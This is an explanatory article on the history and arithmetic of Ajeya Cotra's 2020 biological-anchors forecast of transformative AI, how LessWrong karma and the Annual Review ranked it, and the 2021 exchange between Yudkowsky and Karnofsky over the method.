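# The biological-anchors AI timelines report and its critics: how their standing changed, 2020 to 2026

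## Forecasting AI from computing power, and how the forums rank posts

The biological-anchors report is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the American funder Open Philanthropy, posted a draft on the discussion site LessWrong in September 2020. She used quantities from biology, such as the processing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI system, and then estimated when somebody could pay for that much. Her median date was about 2050. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, rejected the whole method in a long critique on the same site, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". Readers voted on both posts, and in 2026 people were still arguing about who had been right, and about what.

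### The parties

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants in several fields, including reducing risks from advanced AI. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander put its resources at $20 billion and guessed that it held most of the money in AI safety. Its staff's beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive could therefore change what the whole field worked on.

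Cotra had studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley and was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. In the post that introduced the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra asked for feedback, warned that many of the numbers were still in flux, and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media, because the conclusions did not yet reflect the funder's "institutional view". Despite these caveats, Alexander thought a 169-page document likely to affect millions of dollars in grants was fairly formal.

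Yudkowsky began writing about human reasoning on a group blog in 2006 and moved to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. His daily essays there attracted the site's first large readership. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety and was the site's original legal owner. Both sides were therefore arguing before a community that Yudkowsky's writing had gathered, so a vote there is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere.

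### What a timeline is for

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a given level of AI arrives. People usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. But two forecasters may share a median of 2050 while one sees a 2% chance of arrival in the next ten years and the other sees 15%. The early years may matter more than the median to someone deciding how to spend money now.

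Open Philanthropy had taken a position on those early years well before Cotra's report. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He called this estimate moderately robust, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He wrote that without this belief, Open Philanthropy would probably still have kept AI risk among its causes, but not as so high a priority. He based the estimate largely on undocumented conversations, so outsiders had little to check.

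The report was partly an attempt to supply the missing argument. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that Open Philanthropy's decisions depended most on whether there was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for transformative AI within ten to twenty years. If there was, the funder would put more into AI risk relative to its other causes. It would also make more specific bets, since it could guess which institutions would build the technology and perhaps even which kind of software they would use. If the evidence had pointed to forty to eighty years instead, slower investments would have become more appealing, such as working with high-school students, talking to the parents of future AI researchers, trying to influence political parties, or spreading habits of careful reasoning over a generation. Cotra acknowledged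 that the funder had already been betting on the shorter horizon, so the report tested an assumption that was already guiding its spending.

Cotra also objected that other people's forecasts seemed to fall into two groups. Some people expected AI any day now because computers were reaching the power of the brain, while others thought current methods would fail and AI was some seventy years away. Given how little anyone knew, Cotra thought a single broad distribution of probability was more reasonable than two narrow peaks.

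### Transformative AI and AGI

Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI, or TAI, would arrive. Karnofsky had defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and he described several developments that would probably qualify. AI systems might do all the work of human scientists in developing some other world-changing technology. They might do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, at about the cost of human labour. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition.

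Cotra reduced this to one measurable quantity, the growth rate of the world economy. World output grows by 2–3% a year and doubles in about 25 years. Under transformative AI it would grow about ten times as fast. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives this as 20–30% a year, and at 30% output would double in about two and a half years. This is a very high standard, and Luke Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human welfare and power over recorded history, which changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

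Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly what humans can do intellectually. Transformative AI, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* page explains, is defined instead by its effect on the world. Karnofsky meant his term to be more inclusive than AGI. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology enough to count as transformative while remaining poor at much else that people do. Cotra likewise had in mind a model general enough to transform the economy when many copies of it were at work, but "not necessarily full blown AGI".

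AGI could also arrive without being transformative. A laboratory might build a machine that matches people at every intellectual task, yet economic growth might stay near 3% for some years because the machine costs too much to run or because firms and governments are slow to use it. Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, while Yudkowsky wrote about AGI, so anyone comparing their accuracy has to decide first which event counts.

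### Computing power as a yardstick

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, over a vast number of examples until the model performs well. Researchers measure the total computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. A supercomputer that performs 10^17 FLOP per second completes 10^23 FLOP in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^26 is three orders of magnitude more than 10^23.

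*Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), an explanation of the report by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, gives several reasons to forecast from computation rather than from ideas or data. Computation has a standard unit, which ideas do not. Many of the designs behind the recent successes were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them. Training computation had also grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, while measured gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2012 came to a factor of 44. And performance had improved fairly regularly with scale. None of this proves that computation is the bottleneck, and Epoch AI left open whether it would still be the main one a decade later. Cotra also acknowledged to Filan that a shortage of suitable data or training environments could delay transformative AI even after the computation had become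 affordable.

Ray Kurzweil and others had already used the basic idea in the 1990s, when they compared the price of computers with the power of the brain. Cotra added a thorough analysis of training, asking how much more computation it takes to find the right program once a computer is powerful enough to run something like a brain.

A forecast of this kind estimates how much computation the system requires and projects when someone will be able to afford it. The projection depends on three trends. Hardware gets cheaper, so a dollar buys more FLOP. Developers become willing to spend more on a single training run. Algorithms also improve, so a given level of performance takes fewer FLOP, which people in the field call algorithmic progress. In 2020, the standard evidence on algorithmic progress was a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. As Alexander summarises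 it, the computation needed to reach a fixed score fell by a factor of 44 in the seven years after 2012, halving about every sixteen months.

Multiplying the three together gives effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for the gain from better algorithms:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Suppose a company spends $1 million on a training run in 2020, when a dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP. The run uses 10^6 × 10^17 = 10^23 FLOP. Ten years later, the company spends $100 million on a run, a dollar buys ten times as many FLOP, and better algorithms do the same job with a tenth of the operations. The new run uses 10^8 × 10^18 = 10^26 FLOP, but its effective compute is 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. Training the same system with the prices and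 methods of 2020 would have cost $10 billion.

Such a forecast is more sensitive to errors in the assumed pace of growth than to errors in the estimated requirement. At four orders of magnitude a decade, a forecaster who overstates the requirement a thousandfold puts the date only seven or eight years too late. If each of the three trends runs at half the assumed rate, a decade brings a 100-fold gain instead of a 10,000-fold one, and reaching the requirement takes twice as long.

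### Karma and curation

LessWrong readers can vote a post or comment up or down, and the total is its karma. Users also have karma, the sum of what their posts and comments have earned, and their votes count for more as it rises. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength* page, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a user with no karma and two points from a user with 1,000. A post with 100 points may therefore have ordinary upvotes from 100 users with no karma or from 50 users with 1,000. Readers can also cast a strong vote by holding the button down.

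Each week the moderators also pick about three posts they consider especially well written, instructive or otherwise important. They mark these posts as curated and email them to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 by January 2025. Curation brings a post more readers, which can lead to more votes.

The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers. Its posts also appear automatically on LessWrong, where they carry a separate score for each site. Votes from people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum change both scores, while other users' votes change only the LessWrong score. The Alignment Forum score is therefore closer to the opinion of people who work on the subject, though it comes from a much smaller group.

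Neither number measures agreement. LessWrong's moderators ask people to use an upvote to mean "I want to see more of this", so a reader may well upvote a long, careful forecast that they think is mistaken. LessWrong added a separate vote for agreement in 2022, after both the report and the critique had appeared, but only for comments.

Users of the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement with a similar voting system, have pointed out further problems. One contributor to *Forum karma overrates some posts* observed that a post with fifty votes up and thirty down gets the same score as one with twenty up and none down, if all the votes weigh the same, so the score can hide how divided readers were. *Revisiting the karma system* raises the concerns that a fairly small number of heavy voters can decide what everyone else sees, and that scores inflate over the years, which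 favours recent posts. If LessWrong's scores have inflated in the same way, that would favour the critique, which came out fifteen months after the report. A modest gap in karma between the two would be weak evidence of which one readers believed.

### The Annual Review

LessWrong's Annual Review is an attempt to judge posts with more hindsight. Each year, users assess posts from an earlier year in three phases. They first nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. They then write reviews, in which the organisers encourage them to ask what a post added and whether its ideas held up. Authors may review their own work, and LessWrong pays prizes for the most helpful reviews. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022) reports that users nominated 400 posts from 2020, 121 of these received a review, and 211 people voted in the final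 round.

The organisers asked those voters which posts had made "a significant intellectual contribution". Voters could grade a post from good to extremely important, or vote against it. This question is more demanding than whether they would like to see more posts like it, and they answer it a year or more later, with the reviews in front of them. But the organisers did not ask whether the posts were correct. One commenter under Cotra's post called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and, in the same comment, argued that its estimate of the computation required was substantially too high. Someone with that opinion could still vote for the report, so a strong result in the Review is compatible with most voters expecting AI much sooner than 2050.

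In the first Review, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. By the third, which covered 2020, everyone could, and the organisers calculated separate results for high-karma users, all users and members of the Alignment Forum. The three groups did not all rank the same post first.

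## What the 2020 report calculated

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate the year in which a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, a single program that would amount to transformative AI once people were running many copies of it. The project began in conversations with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, but Cotra wrote that the conclusions were her own. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

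For each year, the calculation compares the computation required to train the model with the computation that the biggest spender could afford for one training run, both measured in FLOP. Cotra estimated the required computation for the methods of 2020 and lowered it each year to account for expected improvements in algorithms. The model becomes affordable when the affordable computation exceeds the required computation. Since nobody knew the requirement, Cotra used a probability distribution for it, so the calculation produces a probability that the model is affordable in each year.

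Cotra spent most of her effort estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Nobody had trained one, so she used the human brain, the one known case of general intelligence, as a guide. The computation that went into making a brain can be defined in several ways, so she made six estimates, called anchors, ranging from about 10^28 to about 10^41 FLOP.

### From the brain to the size of a model

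All six anchors depend on an estimate of how much computation a brain performs. Cotra took it from a separate report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. She explained to Filan that the central estimate is based on synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 of them, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to roughly one to ten FLOP, which gives about 10^15 FLOP per second. More complicated computation may happen inside neurons, but the brain has only about a thousandth as many neurons as synapses, so each neuron would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. Cotra called this estimate the most important number in the model, and it was uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude.

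A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, so it might need only a tenth of the computation. But human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. An eye resolves more detail than a camera, is smaller, and takes less energy to make. A solar panel converts sunlight better than a leaf does but costs far more to manufacture. Weighing these considerations, Cotra guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words.

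Next she estimated the number of parameters. The neural networks of 2020 typically used between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input. Judging by how fast people speak, read and react, a model working at human speed might process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. That gives a range of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second for each parameter. Cotra settled on about 30, somewhat above the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale, because developers have a reason to keep the number of parameters down. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 1.75 × 10^11.

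### Data and horizon length

Larger models need more examples to learn from. Cotra combined theory with measurements of existing models and estimated that a model with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 data points. Under this rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two for each parameter.

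The computation needed for each data point depends on how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. Cotra called this time the effective horizon length. She gave Filan these examples. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback immediately. A program that plays the strategy game StarCraft may get feedback only when a ten-minute game ends. A student may work on a mathematics problem for an hour before looking up the answer. For natural selection, a data point is an animal's life, and the feedback is whether the animal reproduced.

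The whole calculation for a neural-network anchor is then

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

where F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. F × H is the computation that goes into one data point, and the rest of the formula is the number of data points. If the horizon doubles, so does the total. The formula leaves out the cost of simulating a world for the model to act in. In a passage that *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes, Cotra argued that this cost was unlikely to have to grow faster than the cost of running the model itself.

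Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into three anchors, each covering a factor of a thousand:

- The short-horizon anchor covers one second to about 17 minutes. Its median requirement is 10^31 FLOP.
- The medium-horizon anchor covers 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.
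- The long-horizon anchor covers 12 days to about 32 years, with a median requirement of 10^38 FLOP.

Cotra's case for long horizons started from how quickly people learn. A model that took over much of the world's work, or did the hardest parts of scientific research, would have to pick up unfamiliar skills about as fast as a person does. Standard training methods are far less efficient. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Researchers had not found a much more efficient method in decades. Cotra therefore expected them to use the ordinary methods to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. But telling which of two models learns better may require watching both learn for a long time.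 Each such comparison took about a generation under natural selection, so months or years seemed a natural first guess for the horizon.

Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, and Cotra checked whether her formula could explain why. She considered a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do, assuming a horizon of one hour, a size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and 3 × 10^9 parameters. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million. Nobody had much reason to spend that much on a program that learns video games. The lack of success was therefore consistent with her framework, but also with the view that the methods themselves were inadequate.

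She also saw several ways researchers might get by with shorter horizons. They can reward a model for steps already known to lead to good results. A long chain of reasoning may break down into short steps that a model can learn one at a time. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI had trained a program with a horizon of only about two minutes to play Dota, a game lasting about 20 minutes. It beat strong human players because it was brilliant in quick fights, although its overall strategy was mediocre.

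A real training run would mix tasks of many lengths, and their average length depends heavily on the mix. Cotra tried a simple rule in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes with a share of 80% and 4.4 years with a share of 20%. That is about 150,000 times as long, and the compute needed for training rises by the same factor. She began the project leaning towards the long end and finished it unsure. Later, Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concluded that horizon length is too hard to measure to be used this way.

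### The lifetime, evolution and genome anchors

The remaining anchors come more directly from biology, and Cotra spent less time on them.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP per second, this comes to 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind had used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, partly because existing programs needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, language and physical objects that a model would have to acquire. The result was a median of 10^27 FLOP, which rose to 10^28 after an adjustment for the behaviour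 of AI companies, described below.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra supposed that developers would have to repeat the work of natural selection since the first animals with neurons, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that the average one did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP per second. That gives 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. Epoch AI notes that Google trained PaLM, a large language model announced in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

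Cotra thought that developers could search more efficiently than evolution did. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its surroundings can support, which may be far more than an efficient search would need, and luck often decides which animals survive. She still left the median at 10^41. This was an easy way to make up for the parts of evolution's work she had omitted, such as whatever came before true neurons. She also wanted the anchor to represent people who thought the requirement was very high.

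The genome anchor lies between these extremes. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so Cotra assumed a model would have 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte, but still perform 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than directly through all possible brains, and researchers might do something similar. A model with so few parameters needs far fewer data points, but Cotra assumed that each data point would last between one and 32 years. The median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

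She doubted that anyone could quickly build such a model. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per second, far more than in the networks of 2020. If a design that saved so much computation were easy to find, researchers would surely have copied it. She found the genome more useful as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long tasks, but the evidence counted against that guess too. The mouse genome is about the same size as the human genome. If one hour-long example per byte of genome were enough to teach a mouse-sized model to learn video games, the training would have cost only $2 million to $3 million, and researchers who had tried to build fast learners would probably have succeeded already.

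### Weighing the anchors

Before Cotra assigned weights, she adjusted all the distributions to reflect that no company had yet trained a transformative model. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million and used about 10^23 FLOP. If so little computation could produce a transformative model, she argued, some company would already have trained one, or at least something of enormous commercial value. She therefore ruled out every requirement below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions towards the top of the range. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly changed the others. Her argument is a fairly mild appeal to efficient markets. She told Filan she found it hard to believe that nobody would have trained a transformative model if it cost $1 million, but could believe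 it if the model cost tens of billions.

She then worked down from the anchor that required the most computation. She gave about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. Researchers had already matched some abilities that animals evolved under strong pressure, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation. And 10^41 FLOP would be enough to train a model more than 100 million times larger than those of 2020. That was so far beyond anything researchers had tried that she doubted even experts could be confident it would fail. The other 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. She thought someone could defend 25% for this, but did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

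For the long-horizon anchor or anything cheaper, she put the chance at about 80%. She regarded this anchor as a simple default that leaned towards caution, since it assumes a brain-sized model, familiar designs, familiar scaling and no shortcuts around long tasks. The medium-horizon anchor received the largest weight, 30%, because researchers would probably find some of those shortcuts. It seemed easier to bring a horizon of months down to hours or days than to bring it down to seconds. She gave 20% to the short-horizon anchor, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training. The long-horizon anchor received 15%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. (Epoch AI's summary gives 15% to the short-horizon anchor and 20% to the long-horizon one.)

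Cotra told Filan that weighting the anchors was the most subjective part of the exercise, and that nearly all the criticism she had received was about it. As a check, she had tried weighting all six anchors equally and using only the three neural-network anchors. Neither change had much effect on the median or on the probability of arrival within 30 years. Equal weights did give quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years, the period Open Philanthropy cared about most, because the lifetime anchor then got more than three times as much weight.

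### How fast the requirement would fall

The requirement described so far assumes the methods of 2020. To estimate it for later years, Cotra needed a rate of algorithmic progress, and her main evidence for that rate was an image-recognition study by OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown.

Hernandez and Brown measured progress on ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into categories. Many researchers turned to neural networks after one called AlexNet did very well on the test in 2012. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt the best openly available designs from the following years, trained each one only until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the FLOP this took. The 44-fold saving comes from comparing AlexNet with EfficientNet-B0, a 2019 design. The six designs they used for the trend fit a steady curve with a halving time of about 16 months.

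OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compared this with Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward cheaper, denser computer chips, which would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period. By this measure, better algorithms had contributed more than better hardware. OpenAI limited the conclusion to tasks that had recently attracted a lot of investment.

For comparison with neural networks, the study also reported that the running time of programs for solving a standard set of optimisation problems had halved on fixed hardware about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra knew of one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress systematically, published by Katja Grace in 2013. She did not examine it in detail because Grace had written most of it before the boom in neural networks. Christiano, who knew Grace's results, thought they implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

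Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, with the requirement halving every two to three and a half years. She gave two main reasons. First, ImageNet is a narrow task with a clear score, and many researchers had worked directly on improving that score. Nobody had a transformative model to measure, so its requirement could fall only when methods developed for images or text turned out to help. Second, a transformative model might need several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and control of movement, and researchers might have to make progress on all of them to halve the total. She accepted that many readers would choose different numbers.

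She also capped the total gain for each anchor, from a factor of 100 for the two that require the least compute to a factor of 100,000 for the evolution anchor. Those two already assume fairly efficient learning, so they leave less room for improvement.

Over 20 years, the requirement falls by a factor of more than 30,000 if it halves every 16 months, about 1,000 if it halves every two years, and about 100 if it halves every three years. Cotra had little to support her choice beyond the arguments above. She wrote in a note at the start of that part of the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any of the model's other main components (quoted in Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, 2026). Later estimates for language models, collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, put the halving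 time at six to eight months.

### What a developer could afford

The affordable computation is the largest training budget multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025, as companies caught up with what the technology was already worth to them, and more slowly afterwards. Her best guess was that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and that this amount would then double every two years.

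The budget could not grow forever, so she capped it at 1% of the annual output of the world's largest national economy. She based this level on very large past projects such as the Manhattan Project. The cap rises by 3% a year as the economy grows.

For hardware, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that this number would double every two and a half years. It would level off at 10^24, about six orders of magnitude above the 2025 figure. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* points out that she considered these price forecasts fairly unreliable after 2040.

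### One anchor worked through to a year

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, shows how the parts fit together. Its median horizon is about 9 hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. The central values for the other inputs are 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^14 parameters, which call for 6.5 × 10^14 data points. So the training run takes

10^16 × (3.2 × 10^4) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

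Cotra combined whole distributions rather than single values, and her median for this anchor was lower, at 3 × 10^34. At 2020 prices, even that amount would have cost about $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output.

The requirement halves every two years from 2020 until it reaches a thousandth of its starting value, the limit Cotra set for this anchor. The affordable amount starts in 2025 at $1 billion × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows both over time, assuming US GDP of $21 trillion in 2020.

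| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2044 | 7.8 × 10^19 | $427 billion | 3.3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

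In 2025 the requirement is more than ten million times what anyone can afford. By 2040 it is about six times the affordable amount. The requirement then stops falling, and the budget reaches its cap about two years later, so cheaper hardware has to close most of the remaining gap. The affordable amount passes the requirement in 2044.

The date moves by several years if the inputs change. Starting from the simpler estimate of 2 × 10^35 FLOP, the crossing comes around 2050, because growth is slow near the end. If algorithms improve only a hundredfold in total, it comes around 2051. If the requirement instead keeps halving every 16 months without limit, the rate Hernandez and Brown found for ImageNet, it comes around 2039.

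The same arithmetic gives a rough date when a developer could afford the median requirement for each of the other anchors under Cotra's assumptions. She did not publish these dates.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total gain | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold | 2036 |
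| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2078 |

The anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, but their dates span only 50 years because the amount of computation that people can afford grows exponentially. The model gives a date in the mid-2030s if we assume short horizons are enough, and in the 2060s if we assume long horizons are needed.

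### The forecast and its caveats

Each anchor is a wide distribution around its median. Cotra told Filan that the combined estimate of the requirement covered about 22 orders of magnitude. She turned it into a forecast by calculating how much of the distribution would be affordable in each year.

According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The 2100 figure is well below 100% partly because she assumed that if all six anchors were too low, transformative AI would not arrive before 2100.

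She also ran the model with more conservative and more aggressive inputs, all of which she considered reasonable. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the resulting probabilities. By 2036, the year in Karnofsky's earlier forecast, they are 2% with the conservative inputs, 18% with her best guess and 45% with the aggressive inputs. By 2100 they are 60%, 80% and 90%. The conservative median is 2090. Cotra's own overall estimate was about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. This supported the claim of at least 10% by 2036 that Open Philanthropy had been acting on, but the support depended heavily on her choice of inputs, since the 2036 figure ranged from 2% to 45%.

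All these figures are dates when the computation becomes affordable, which Cotra used as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. The real date could be earlier if developers found a cheaper route, such as combining many specialised programs to transform the economy. It could also be later if they lacked data or training environments. Cotra thought the model was probably too optimistic about the next few years, when regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays. She thought it was probably too pessimistic about the distant future, because researchers would by then have had decades to find approaches other than enlarging the models of 2020.

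Filan raised another possible delay. A run of 10^30 FLOP on a machine that performs 10^20 FLOP per second would take about 100,000 days, so developers might be able to pay for the computation long before they could finish it. Cotra replied that they could process many data points at once. With 100 million data points, for example, they might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 sequential steps. She thought this would probably work for the anchors with low and middle compute requirements but was unsure about those with the highest, and she had not included the delay in the model.

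In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra explained that the numbers were still in flux because she had concentrated on the structure of the framework. She had written most of the text before July 2020, had not yet fully taken in the comments she had received since then, and warned that there "may well be some errors". She published the spreadsheet and code with the text, so readers could replace any input they disagreed with and see the resulting date.

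## Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply, December 2021

Yudkowsky wrote the critique as a series of conversations, most of them imaginary. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a character called Eliezer argues with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, questions the futurist Ray Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004, dismisses an anonymous internet user in about 2006, and finally debates a character called OpenPhil about Cotra's report. Another character, Humbali, keeps accusing Eliezer of overconfidence. The OpenPhil lines are Yudkowsky's guesses at how Open Philanthropy would defend itself, and at one point he left a reply blank because he could not predict it.

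Karnofsky replied on 23 December 2021 in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that the report was the largest influence on his own timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. About half of his reply is quotation, because he thought that critics often misdescribed the work they attacked and that Yudkowsky had done so here. He had already made much of his case in a slightly earlier post for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

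### Computing power is one unknown among three

In his central argument, Yudkowsky wrote that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder with a given amount of knowledge would need. Anyone can graph the available computing power, but there is no good measure of the knowledge, and people know almost nothing about how the computing power required changes with it. As hardware gets cheaper and knowledge grows, the available computing power must at some point exceed the requirement. Yudkowsky thought this justified confidence that AGI would arrive eventually, but did not think it could be used to predict when.

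Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a joke he called Moore's Law of Mad Science: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Suppose somebody estimates that destroying the world now takes an IQ of 200, and the cleverest people have 190. By the law, the gap will close in 15 years. But the estimator made up the figure of 200, so the 15-year forecast is worthless even if the law is true. Estimating the threshold in five different ways, with wide margins around each answer, would not help, because none of the estimates would be evidence about the real threshold. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's forecast had the same problem, because she had a real trend in the price of computation but used biology to estimate how much computation AI would need.

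He even suspected that the report's many alternative calculations did harm, because readers tend to trust a long document full of careful caveats. He thought the uncertainty was large enough that Cotra should have discarded the model. He pointed out that people had foreseen aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. He expected good information about the timing of AGI at most about two years in advance, and perhaps only for people at the leading edge of research. He thought everyone else should make plans that would work with two years' warning or less.

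Karnofsky replied that a forecaster does not need to know which route developers will take to transformative AI. He quoted Cotra's argument that by the time a developer can afford one particular route, somebody will plausibly have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. On this argument, a forecaster only needs to find the cost of one route that would work. Karnofsky called this bounding the date rather than pinpointing it.

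In an earlier post, Karnofsky had compared the two approaches using climate models. He understood climate modellers to estimate every major influence on temperature and combine the results into a best guess. Cotra left out influences that anyone could already identify and that would almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of finding training data. He therefore used her work to support a different kind of claim, for example that it would be surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by 2100.

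Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. His OpenPhil character asks whether the calculation gives at least a "soft upper bound", a limit that the true figure will probably not exceed. His Eliezer character answers that this assumes the route would work at all. Yudkowsky thought that assumption was probably false. He suspected that a GPT design enlarged to the size Cotra called human would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly the level he would expect of a GPT-4. Karnofsky did not think the exact GPT design would be enough either, but he thought the assumption was probably true. He considered something close to that design a strong contender, given an enormous amount of computation and decades to improve the methods and training environments. Neither gave much evidence, although much of their disagreement depends on this assumption.

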